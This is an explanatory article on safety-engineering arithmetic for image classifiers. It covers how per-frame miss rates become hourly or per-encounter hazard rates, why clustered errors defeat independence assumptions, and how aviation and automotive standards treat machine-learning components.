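# Failure-rate arithmetic for classifiers whose errors cluster

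## Failure rates, demands and frames

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "pedestrian", "stop sign" or "empty track". Developers measure it by its error rate, the share of test pictures it gets wrong. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and rail instead limit how often a system may fail dangerously per hour of operation, or how likely it may be to fail on an occasion when it has to act. Building a classifier into a safety-critical machine therefore requires converting an error rate per picture into a failure rate per hour or per occasion. If the errors are independent, this takes little more than multiplication. But image classifiers' errors tend to cluster on particular scenes and kinds of object, and the same multiplication can then be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

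### Safety cases

The result of the conversion goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, and in regulated industries an authority decides whether to accept it. Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister's answer in the record of the British Parliament, concerns software that was to protect a nuclear power station in Suffolk against a major accident. The minister said the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software being used until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

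A number in a safety case is a claim about future behaviour. Nobody can establish a limit of one failure in a billion hours by running a machine for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. The safety case has to derive the figure from shorter tests, the known reliability of parts and assumptions, all of which a reviewer has to check. A study group that advised the British nuclear authorities therefore wanted official guidance to recognise how much confidence a risk assessment deserves, alongside the risk figure itself (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). The group also judged that the reliability levels anyone can demonstrate for software are "quite modest", and that safety cases should not require more.

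### The aviation scale

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), limits the probability of a failure condition in large passenger aircraft according to the severity of its effects. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people in and around it.

The unit is the average probability per flight hour. Engineers calculate it by predicting how many times the failure condition will occur over the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type, then dividing by the total hours those airplanes will fly. In practice, they usually take the probability of the failure condition on a flight of average length and divide it by the length of that flight in hours. For example, a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁹ on an average flight of three hours gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ per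 flight hour.

The last two columns below show each limit applied to an invented fleet of 1,000 airplanes that fly 60,000 hours each, or 6 × 10⁷ hours in total.

| Severity | Typical effects | Allowed probability | Upper limit per flight hour | Expected cases per airplane | Expected cases in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ | 60 | 60,000 |
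| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 600 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 | 6 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00006 | 0.06 |

The fleet column roughly fits the FAA's verbal definitions, under which an extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the life of all airplanes of a type and an extremely improbable one should never occur. The limits apply to each failure condition separately. For the two strictest limits, the FAA can accept a rate up to three times the limit as still "on the order of" it, so the example's 2 × 10⁻⁹ could pass as extremely improbable. The manufacturer need not calculate anything for minor effects.

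The FAA calls its numerical limits guidelines, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and the FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If two sensors share a power supply, for example, the loss of both counts as one failure, and the manufacturer may not multiply their probabilities to get a much smaller one.

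### Failure on demand

Some systems are idle most of the time. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, has to act only when the plant enters a potentially dangerous state. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, so they measure the system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act.

The Sizewell B power station in Suffolk has two protection systems. According to the plans in Hansard (1989), a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against only the more likely ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give the target probabilities of failure on demand as 10⁻³ for the software-based primary system and a stricter 10⁻⁴ for the hardwired secondary one.

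IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts targets of this kind into four safety integrity levels. Level 3 covers probabilities of failure on demand from 10⁻⁴ up to 10⁻³, and level 4, the strictest, covers those from 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴. These bands are for functions that rarely have to act. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard limits failures per hour. Salako and Zhao make the same distinction in statistical terms. An assessor of an on-demand system counts successes and failures over a series of separate trials, while an assessor of a continuously operating system works with a rate over time.

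A probability of failure on demand can be converted to an hourly failure rate only if we know how often demands occur. In their 2000 survey *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini compare the 10⁻⁹ per hour required of airliner flight control with the 10⁻⁴ per demand required of some reactor protection systems, and call the second requirement relatively modest. It is modest in the sense that demonstrating it takes thousands of demands rather than billions of hours. But if the reactor produces one demand a year, or one in 8,760 hours, a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ amounts to 10⁻⁴ ÷ 8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. With one demand an hour, the same system would have 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour.

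A classifier partly fits both patterns. It processes frames continuously, where a frame is one image (or one sensor sweep) together with the classifier's output for it. This continuous operation suggests a failure rate per hour. But safety depends on the classifier only when there is something to recognise, so each object it has to recognise looks more like a demand.

### Random and systematic failure

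Engineers first developed both measures for parts that break. A relay wears, so it may fail tomorrow under the same conditions in which it worked today. Engineers call this random hardware failure and estimate its rate from the records of many similar relays. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. All software failures are systematic because software is, in the words of Littlewood and Strigini, "pure design". If a program fails on an input, it will fail again on that input, given the same internal state and timing, until someone removes the fault.

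Civil aviation handles the two kinds of failure by different means. The FAA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Manufacturers traditionally found such errors by exhaustive tests and direct inspection. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex, highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. It therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. This work is more rigorous when the effects of a malfunction could be worse.

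A program whose malfunction could destroy the aircraft is therefore assigned the strictest development assurance level rather than a failure probability. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, which derives requirements for a sign detector in an aircraft braking aid, Pai (2025) notes that the prevailing guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The probability calculations also leave out software. A fault tree, the diagram engineers use to trace an unwanted event back to combinations of smaller failures, includes hardware failures but, by recommended practice, not mistakes in conventional software.

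Littlewood and Strigini argue that systematic failures need to be described with probability just as much as failures caused by physical wear, such as the wear of a relay. The word "systematic", they argue, describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures will occur in use. Nobody can predict every input that a program will receive, and nobody knows which of the untried inputs would make it fail, since a developer who knew would repair the fault.

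Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that rigorous development can substitute for direct evidence of reliability. Standards prescribe stricter practices for higher reliability targets, and developers who have followed the practices often claim the corresponding reliability, but the two knew of no evidence that this inference is sound. They add that good process sometimes yields very unreliable products. Their objection does not make the aviation approach unreasonable. Somebody has to decide whether the software is fit for use before the first flight, when there is no direct evidence for a figure like 10⁻⁹ per hour, and developers can at least meet a demand for rigour and have their compliance checked.

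Nuclear engineers who build probabilistic models of a whole plant want a figure for software failure so that they can include it alongside failures of pumps and valves. A research report for ONR, the British nuclear regulator, found that they lack guidance on how to produce best estimates for software, and that without good estimates the software entries can artificially dominate the results.

Development assurance can give confidence that a classifier's code does what the developers intended, but that is the smaller part of the problem. A neural network can run exactly as intended on flawless hardware and still mistake a cyclist for a shadow, because its training examples do not determine the right answer for every image it will receive. Some errors will remain, and testers can measure how many. Pai therefore includes insufficient performance of the sign detector in the fault tree as an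 event with a probability, which he calls a departure from conventional practice. At the time, aviation bodies were still drafting their guidance on machine learning and could draw on preparatory studies such as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024).

### The failure probability of a fixed classifier

A trained classifier that no longer learns is a fixed function. It returns the same label every time it receives exactly the same picture, so it is either always right about that picture or always wrong. In a statement such as "this classifier fails with probability 0.001", the randomness is therefore in which pictures the classifier will receive, not in the classifier itself.

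Two terms make this exact. The failure region, F, is the set of inputs on which the fixed classifier is wrong. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use; P(x) stands for the share of input x. The failure probability p is then the share of the operational profile that falls in the failure region:

p = Σ P(x), with the sum taken over all inputs x in F.

Pai defines a trained model's failure probability by the same sum and interprets it as the long-run frequency of wrong responses when inputs arrive at random according to the profile.

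For example, a pedestrian detector might receive only four kinds of frame. It is right on the first three kinds and always wrong on the last.

| Kind of frame | Share in town | Share on country roads | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.800 | 0.700 | Right |
| Dusk | 0.150 | 0.150 | Right |
| Night, street lighting | 0.049 | 0.130 | Right |
| Night, no lighting, dark clothing | 0.001 | 0.020 | Wrong |

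The detector's failure probability is 0.001 in town and 0.020 on country roads, twenty times as high, although the detector and its failure region are the same. A failure probability therefore depends on both the classifier and the operational profile, and a safety case that quotes the probability without the profile is incomplete.

The same holds for error rates from testing. If the developers collect equally many test pictures of each kind, the detector's error rate is 0.25, which matches its failure probability in neither town nor country. An error rate estimates the failure probability only if the test pictures have the same mix as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this is often difficult to achieve even for ordinary software. For a camera on public roads, far more than four conditions are relevant.

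A second limit of p is that the sum of shares is the same whatever order the inputs arrive in. Pai's interpretation assumes that inputs are drawn in random order from all the frames the camera will ever record, but a real camera delivers its frames in sequence. To calculate the chance of several misses in a short series of images, Pai has to add the assumption that the result for each image is independent of the others. That assumption does not follow from the definition of p and needs separate evidence.

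### Independent and clustered errors

A miss is a frame in which the classifier does not correctly detect an object that is present. Errors are independent if knowing that one has occurred does not change the probability of the next. If the miss probability is p per frame, the chance of a miss straight after another miss is then still p, and the chance of missing k given frames in a row is pᵏ. Errors are clustered if one error makes further errors more likely in the same encounter, scene or kind of object. The chance of a miss straight after another miss is then greater than p, often far greater.

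Errors are likely to cluster in consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves half a metre between frames. A pedestrian in dark clothing therefore appears in the same light and at almost the same size in both. If one frame is in the failure region, the next probably is too. Ordinary software has the same weakness, which Salako and Zhao describe as a trajectory of inputs through the failure region.

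A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour. Suppose every frame contains a relevant object and the classifier has a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. There will then be 108 misses an hour.

A classifier that processes 30 frames per second and misses an object in 108 frames over an hour of driving has a per-frame miss rate of 0.001, however those misses are distributed. If they are single frames spread across the hour, they occur about 33 seconds apart on average, and each object is visible to the classifier again a thirtieth of a second later. If they are consecutive frames of one object, that object goes undetected for 3.6 seconds, in which a car moving at 15 metres per second covers 54 metres.

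The 108 misses in each hour are not 108 dangerous failures. On the aviation scale, 108 failures an hour would be about a hundred thousand times the limit for minor effects, so a reviewer who counted every miss as a failure would have to reject every camera on the market. The natural unit is the encounter, one meeting with an object or situation that the system must recognise, which usually spans many frames. The car may well react in time in every encounter during the first hour, but the second hour contains at least one long gap that could kill somebody.

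If misses were independent, the second hour would be practically impossible. The chance of missing two given consecutive frames would be 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶, so at about 108,000 frames an hour, a pair of consecutive misses would occur about once every nine hours. Three in a row would occur about once in 9,300 hours, and the chance of 108 in a row from any given starting frame would be 10⁻³²⁴. An engineer who assumes independence therefore rules out the 3.6-second gap before looking at any data. The data from the second hour would contradict that assumption, because 107 of the 108 misses (99 per cent) are directly followed by another miss, while independence predicts 0.1 per cent.

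## Turning an hourly target into a target per encounter

Engineers can treat an encounter like a demand and use the number of encounters per hour to convert an hourly target into a target per encounter. They also have to allow for missed encounters that hurt nobody. A missed encounter is one in which the misses are so many, or so badly placed, that the system does not act in time. The conversion has three factors:

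hazard rate per hour = r × m × d

- r is the number of encounters per hour.
- m is the probability that the system misses an encounter.
- d is the probability that a missed encounter does harm.

The hazard rate is the expected number of harmful events per hour of operation. The largest acceptable m is the tolerable hazard rate divided by r × d.

Take a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and 2 encounters in 24 hours, the figures of an obstacle detector for freight trains. Then r = 2 ÷ 24, or about 0.083 per hour. If every missed encounter does harm, d is 1 and the allowance is

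m = 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.083 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶,

or one missed encounter in about 830,000. A single train with two encounters a day would need more than 1,100 years to have that many. If only one missed encounter in ten does harm, the allowance rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The formula holds whether or not missed encounters are independent. A detector that misses ten encounters in one foggy night and none for the rest of the decade has the same expected number of misses as a detector that misses one a year. But clustering within an encounter does matter, because it affects m.

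However, d has to be the probability of harm among missed encounters, not among all encounters. The difference is large when the classifier fails mostly in dangerous conditions, as in this invented example:

| | Share of encounters | Probability of a missed encounter | Probability that a missed encounter does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Night | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 |

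Averaged over all encounters, m is 3.45 × 10⁻⁶. The correct probability of harm, d, is 0.71, because 87 per cent of the missed encounters happen at night. With 0.083 encounters per hour, the hazard rate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the tolerable rate. Using the average d over all encounters, 0.17, would give 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about half the tolerable rate.

### Rare encounters

If encounters are 100 times rarer, the allowance per encounter is 100 times larger. The table keeps the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour and assumes that every missed encounter does harm. All periods refer to continuous operation.

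| Encounters | r per hour | Largest acceptable m | Lowest acceptable detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a day | 8.3 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.99988% |
| 2 in 100 days | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.988% |
| 2 in 27 years | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 98.8% |
| 2 in 2,700 years | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | No limit | 0% |

The last row matters for a large fleet. Ten thousand vehicles that each run for 2,400 hours a year cover 24 million hours, so together they have two such encounters a year. The fleet could miss both every year and still stay below 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour.

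An hourly target limits total harm but barely limits the miss rate for any one rare kind of object. An operator might accept this for a fallen tree of an unusual shape. It is much harder to accept if the rare object is a person in a wheelchair, who could then be relying on a detector that never detects wheelchairs. A reviewer who objects has to ask for a limit on m for that kind of object, which means splitting the rate by kind.

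An allowance that relies on obstacles being rare also depends on where the system operates. On a line with ten times as many obstacles, the same detector has ten times the hazard rate, so the safety case needs evidence for both r and m.

### The decomposition in ISO 21448

Car makers use the same split under ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a collision with an object that the sensors and software failed to recognise. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, write the standard's decomposition as

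E[HB] = P(HB | Trigger) × E[Trigger].

HB stands for hazardous behaviour, and the trigger is the condition required for that behaviour to occur. E[HB] and E[Trigger] are their average rates, per hour or per kilometre. In the standard's example, the hazardous behaviour is failing to detect an object until a crash is unavoidable. This can happen only when an object is present, so E[Trigger] corresponds to r and P(HB | Trigger) to m.

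A separate calculation in ISO 21448 supplies d, as the product of three conditional probabilities:

- the probability that the hazardous behaviour occurs in circumstances where it could do harm
- the probability that nobody can then control the situation
- the probability that the result is severe enough to count as harm

For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, d is 0.05. A tolerable harm rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour then allows 2 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous behaviours per hour, and with two encounters a day, m can be at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. It is easy to count some of these probabilities twice. If the definition of the hazardous behaviour already includes an unavoidable crash, the first two probabilities are 1, and only severity can reduce d.

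Betschinske and colleagues repeat several warnings from earlier work by Putze and others. The chain of probabilities assumes that each step depends only on the one before. If several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, the engineer has to add their contributions. The probabilities may also depend on the system itself, since an automated car influences which situations it gets into. For example, a car that keeps longer distances than human drivers will have a different d from the one in human traffic records.

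Under the standard's rule for confidence, if an upper limit for the trigger rate is wrong with probability at most α₁, and an upper limit for the conditional probability is wrong with probability at most α₂, their product is an upper limit with confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). For example, a survey of the line might show with 97.5 per cent confidence that there are at most 0.1 encounters per hour. The detector then has to meet m = 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. If the test of the detector also gives 97.5 per cent confidence, the combined claim has 95 per cent confidence. If each limit had only 95 per cent confidence, the combined claim would have 90 per cent.

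The split lets developers estimate each term from whatever data suit it best. Traffic counts may give the trigger rate, and recorded encounters may give the miss probability. Without the split, a road test would have to cover enough hours to measure the hazard itself. Betschinske and colleagues describe one application to emergency braking systems that sometimes brake for no reason. Such a system falsely predicts collisions more often than it brakes for them, so engineers can set a limit on false predictions and check it sooner than a limit on false braking. But they also need the probability that a false prediction leads to braking. Simulations showed that estimating this probability from the road test takes additional data, and recordings from an older vehicle help only if someone can show that its false predictions are distributed in the same way.

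Nobody has yet established how to show this. The same is true for an image classifier whose m comes from recordings made with an older camera. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road testing and judged that all had substantial shortcomings and none could replace road testing altogether.

### The share of misses that do harm

Setting d to 1 is safe but strict, so developers have a reason to look for a smaller value. None of the published figures that look like estimates of d can be used directly in the formula.

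In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) modelled the mean time between failures of an automated vehicle, where a failure is a collision. Their model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a traffic situation where such an error would cause a collision. They took the situations from HighD, a set of drone recordings covering 150 hours of traffic on German motorways, and looked only at cars following another vehicle. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle in front was braking or if the car behind would reach it within five seconds.

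| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 0.199. The paper also prints 0.176 for this sum, but that is the value for the middle speed range alone. Oboril and colleagues therefore state that 19.9 per cent of severe perception errors can become vehicle-level failures. A target of one collision in 10⁷ hours would then allow about 5 × 10⁻⁷ severe errors per hour.

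The 19.9 per cent is a share of driving time, not an observed share of errors that led to a collision. It equals d only if the classifier is no more likely to miss a vehicle in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. The model assumes this, and the example of day and night shows how far off the result can be if the assumption is false. The data also came from human drivers. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each further recording, and concluded that HighD did not represent German motorway driving sufficiently.

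Clustering affects the other half of Oboril and colleagues' calculation. They ran a lidar-based detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Their model treats every frame as a new situation, so it uses 17 errors, or 12.1 per hour (the paper prints "per second"), and predicts a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead gives 2.1 per hour and a collision about every 2.3 hours. They acknowledged the problem and planned to include the duration of errors in later work. Neither result describes a modern vehicle, because the detector was an academic one that found around 90 per cent of objects, and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary.

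Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, grade each error by the effort needed to avoid its consequences. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss, and call the miss critical if that braking is at least 4 metres per second squared. For a phantom object, they calculate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it. They report that 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds when they tested three detection systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2.

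When they counted only missed objects, 68 to 81 per cent fell below the critical line, depending on the system, the data and whether the object was a car or a truck. This approach suits encounters better than the 2022 model does because it follows each object over time and gives it one score, so 40 missed frames of the same car count once.

But the result depends heavily on which objects are counted as possible obstacles. The main analysis includes any object that the car could reach within five seconds if both moved within generous limits, regardless of lanes or road boundaries. About 90 per cent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were not in the car's path, and they were typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47, or from 23 per cent to 0.4 per cent of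 some 12,700 missed objects. The smaller figure may be too low, because the stricter check can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause.

An error below the threshold can still be harmful. In one recording from Argoverse 2, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding a collision required only moderate braking, which peaked at 2.4 metres per second squared, well below the critical line, but a car that never detected the vehicle would not have braked at all. The metrics describe how hard it is to avoid a collision once the system has detected the object, while d also depends on whether the system detects it in time. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding cases worth examining, not for safety certification.

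To claim a d below 1, a developer therefore needs evidence from the actual system, such as a simulation that replays missed encounters and lets the vehicle brake and steer. Without such evidence, a reviewer should insist on d = 1.

### Common mistakes

Some developers multiply the error rate per frame by the number of frames per hour and call the product a hazard rate. With 108,000 frames an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would then require a miss rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ per frame, which no test can demonstrate. The product is the expected number of missed frames per hour, so as a hazard rate it is conservative, but usually too conservative to be useful. Developers may then make the dangerous assumption that frames fail independently to bring the number down.

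In aviation, failure rates per flight can also be confused with rates per flight hour. Suppose a camera has to recognise the runway once per flight and fails to do so with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷. If flights last four hours on average, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failure conditions. If they last half an hour, the rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the limit. The rates differ only because the number of hours between landings differs. A safety case that gives the figure per flight hour should therefore also give the average flight time and the probability per landing.

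The most dangerous mistake is to average over time in which there was nothing to detect. A detector of runway signs, for example, gains a great many correct frames if its developers include the cruise. Suppose a train detector has two encounters a day, each visible for 10 seconds. Obstacles are then in view for 20 of the day's 86,400 seconds. If the detector misses one encounter in 200 completely and makes no other errors, its miss rate over all frames is

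0.005 × 20 ÷ 86,400 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

An engineer who puts this number into the formula as m gets 0.083 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or just under 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the detector passes. But the real m is 0.005, so the hazard rate is 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and the train hits something every 100 days on average. The engineer's result is too low by a factor of 4,320 because it counts the rarity of obstacles twice, once in r and once in the average. m must be calculated per encounter, not over all frames or all hours.

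### What current guidance asks for

No guidance for machine learning prescribes how to convert an error rate to a hazard rate. ISO 21448 comes closest with its worked examples, but developers have to choose and justify the tolerable rate themselves, for instance by comparison with human drivers. For such a comparison, Oboril and colleagues used German accident statistics for 2019 and found one severe accident in about 130,000 hours of motorway driving. That is 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 77 times the tolerable rate in the train example.

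Developers also have to show that their tests cover the relevant situations well enough, including hazardous ones that nobody had thought of. According to Betschinske and colleagues, there is no consensus on how much testing this takes. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, supplements ISO 21448.

In aviation, the most detailed text is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Issue 02 (March 2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. When a safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA expects the performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. Developers may derive this estimate from the expected error on new data, but they have to account for the fact that such errors are averages. EASA acknowledges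 in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

The concept paper's example procedure includes steps directly relevant to clustered errors. Developers study and describe the operating conditions in which the model's errors are unusually high. They also analyse how later processing, such as combining several frames, changes the failure probabilities. If they rely on duplicate components, they have to take particular care that the duplicates bring the expected improvement, for example by checking that their errors are uncorrelated. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in items that need either of the two strictest development assurance levels.

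EASA (2026) lists a successor, Proposed Issue 03, which the agency published on 3 June 2026. EASA's announcement set a comment deadline of 12 August and describes the additions as more advanced automation and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning. The agency is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this proposal as a generic framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to individual fields of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards such field-specific requirements.

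Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 by the American body SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard for developing aeronautical products with AI and getting them approved. Comments on the draft were due by mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's list of deliverables calls the document a draft and gives the date 31 December 2026. A safety case that refers to the standard should therefore name the exact version and, whichever version it uses, justify its own figures for r, m and d.

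## From missed frames to a missed object

The allowance m applies to whole encounters, but most developers only know how often their classifier misses a single frame. To calculate how often it misses an object over a whole encounter, they also need the confirmation rule, which turns frame results into a decision, and the strength of the dependence between misses in the same encounter. The confirmation rule can be read from the software, but the dependence is much harder to establish, and engineers often assume there is none.

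The runway-sign detector that Pai analyses is a good example because he publishes every step from the safety objective down to the miss rate per frame.

### The runway-sign detector

The detector is part of a braking aid for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the airport while the airplane taxis, and a neural network detects No Entry signs. When the software confirms a sign, the aid warns the crew. Pilots still have to watch for the signs, so a faulty or missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

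A fault tree divides this limit among the parts of the system and allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the detector fails to confirm. The airplane meets two signs on an average four-hour flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He still labels it "per flight", but it is now the allowance for one sign, or m in the formula of the previous section. At r = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 signs per hour, this allowance equals 10⁻⁴ missing warnings per flight hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole failure condition.

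At the top taxi speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the detector has roughly 1.2 seconds to recognise a sign. It has to do so from at most 85 metres away. The airplane covers 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared, which leaves roughly 19 metres for detection. Pai works with 12 frames, a number he takes from an earlier safety assessment of the same aid.

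The confirmation rule is at least 6 detections in 12 frames, in any order. The system therefore misses a sign if at least 7 of the 12 frames are misses. If every frame has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

m = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, with the sum taken over i = 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of 12. Pai plots this sum for different values of p and finds that it reaches the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. To leave a margin, he requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per frame. The sum then has these terms:

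| Misses in 12 frames | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| **Total** | | **5.0 × 10⁻⁵** |

Under this model, a network that fails on one picture in ten would be good enough, because the system would miss about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the objective allows.

The result is sensitive to the details of the calculation even if independence holds. The earlier assessment used a Poisson distribution, confirmed a sign after 5 detections and allowed 0.19 misses per frame. Pai considers the justification weak, and the binomial sum supports his view, since it gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ with those values, twice the objective. The calculation also overstates the benefit of requiring fewer detections, because it covers only scenes that contain a sign and so leaves out false alarms. Pai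 leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that ignoring them makes his requirements too optimistic.

### The same miss rate with clustered misses

Now suppose that one sign in a hundred is hard to recognise, perhaps because the paint has faded or the sun is low behind it. The detector misses these signs in 90 per cent of frames and all others in 9.19 per cent. The average miss rate is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0919 = 0.100,

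so the detector meets the requirement per frame. To keep the sum simple, misses are still independent within each group, and the same binomial formula applies to each.

| Signs | Share | Misses per frame | Probability of missing the sign | Contribution to m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9995 | 0.0100 |
| Other | 0.99 | 0.0919 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00003 |
| **All** | **1** | **0.100** | | **0.0100** |

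The system misses one sign in a hundred. That is 50 times the objective and 200 times what the binomial model predicted from the same average. At 0.5 signs per hour, this rate gives 5 × 10⁻³ missing warnings per flight hour, five times the limit for the whole failure condition.

One hard sign in a hundred is already far more than the objective can bear. Let q be the share of signs that the detector never sees, and let it miss all others in a tenth of frames, independently. Then

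m = q + (1 − q) × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

Setting m to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives q = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about one sign in 6,700. If a larger fraction of signs is invisible to the detector, it fails its objective, however well it detects the rest.

The miss rate per frame hardly shows this, because the invisible signs raise it only from 0.1000 to 0.1001. Pai proposes testing the detector on 26,393 images. He gets that number from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. With that many images, the probability that the measured miss rate is more than 0.012 from the true one is at most 0.001. That margin is about 90 times the shift that the invisible signs cause. If the testers took 12 images of each of about 2,200 signs, the images would no longer be independent, and there would be a 72 per cent chance that the test included none of the invisible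 signs.

Assuming independence also overstates the benefit of a faster camera. If the camera took 24 frames in the same 1.2 seconds and the rule required 12 detections, the binomial model would put m at 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, almost 600 times lower than before. But the system would still miss the sign with faded paint, because the detector would fail in about 22 frames instead of 11.

### How far the average can mislead

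A miss rate of 0.1 limits m even if nothing is known about dependence. Twelve frames contain 1.2 misses on average, and every missed sign has at least 7, so the share of missed signs is at most 1.2 ÷ 7 = 0.171. The table shows five detectors with the same average miss rate of 0.1.

| Pattern of misses | Missed signs | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| One or two misses for every sign | 0 | 0 |
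| Independent misses | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 1% of signs missed in 90% of frames, the rest in 9.19% | 0.010 | 50 |
| 10% of signs never seen, the rest always | 0.10 | 500 |
| 17.1% of signs missed in exactly 7 frames, the rest in none | 0.171 | 857 |

The last pattern is contrived, but the limit it reaches is useful to a reviewer. A developer who wants to rely on the frame rate alone, without any assumption about dependence, needs

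p ≤ 7 × (2 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ 12 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

This is about 860 times stricter than the requirement of 0.1. Any looser requirement, up to 0.1, depends on evidence, or hope, that misses are spread out.

### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai knows that the assumption is false for a fixed network and a sequence of similar images. He argues that this does not invalidate the requirements, because he uses the binomial model only to set them. Whoever verifies the detector must use dependent data, as the camera would deliver it, and may not use the binomial model.

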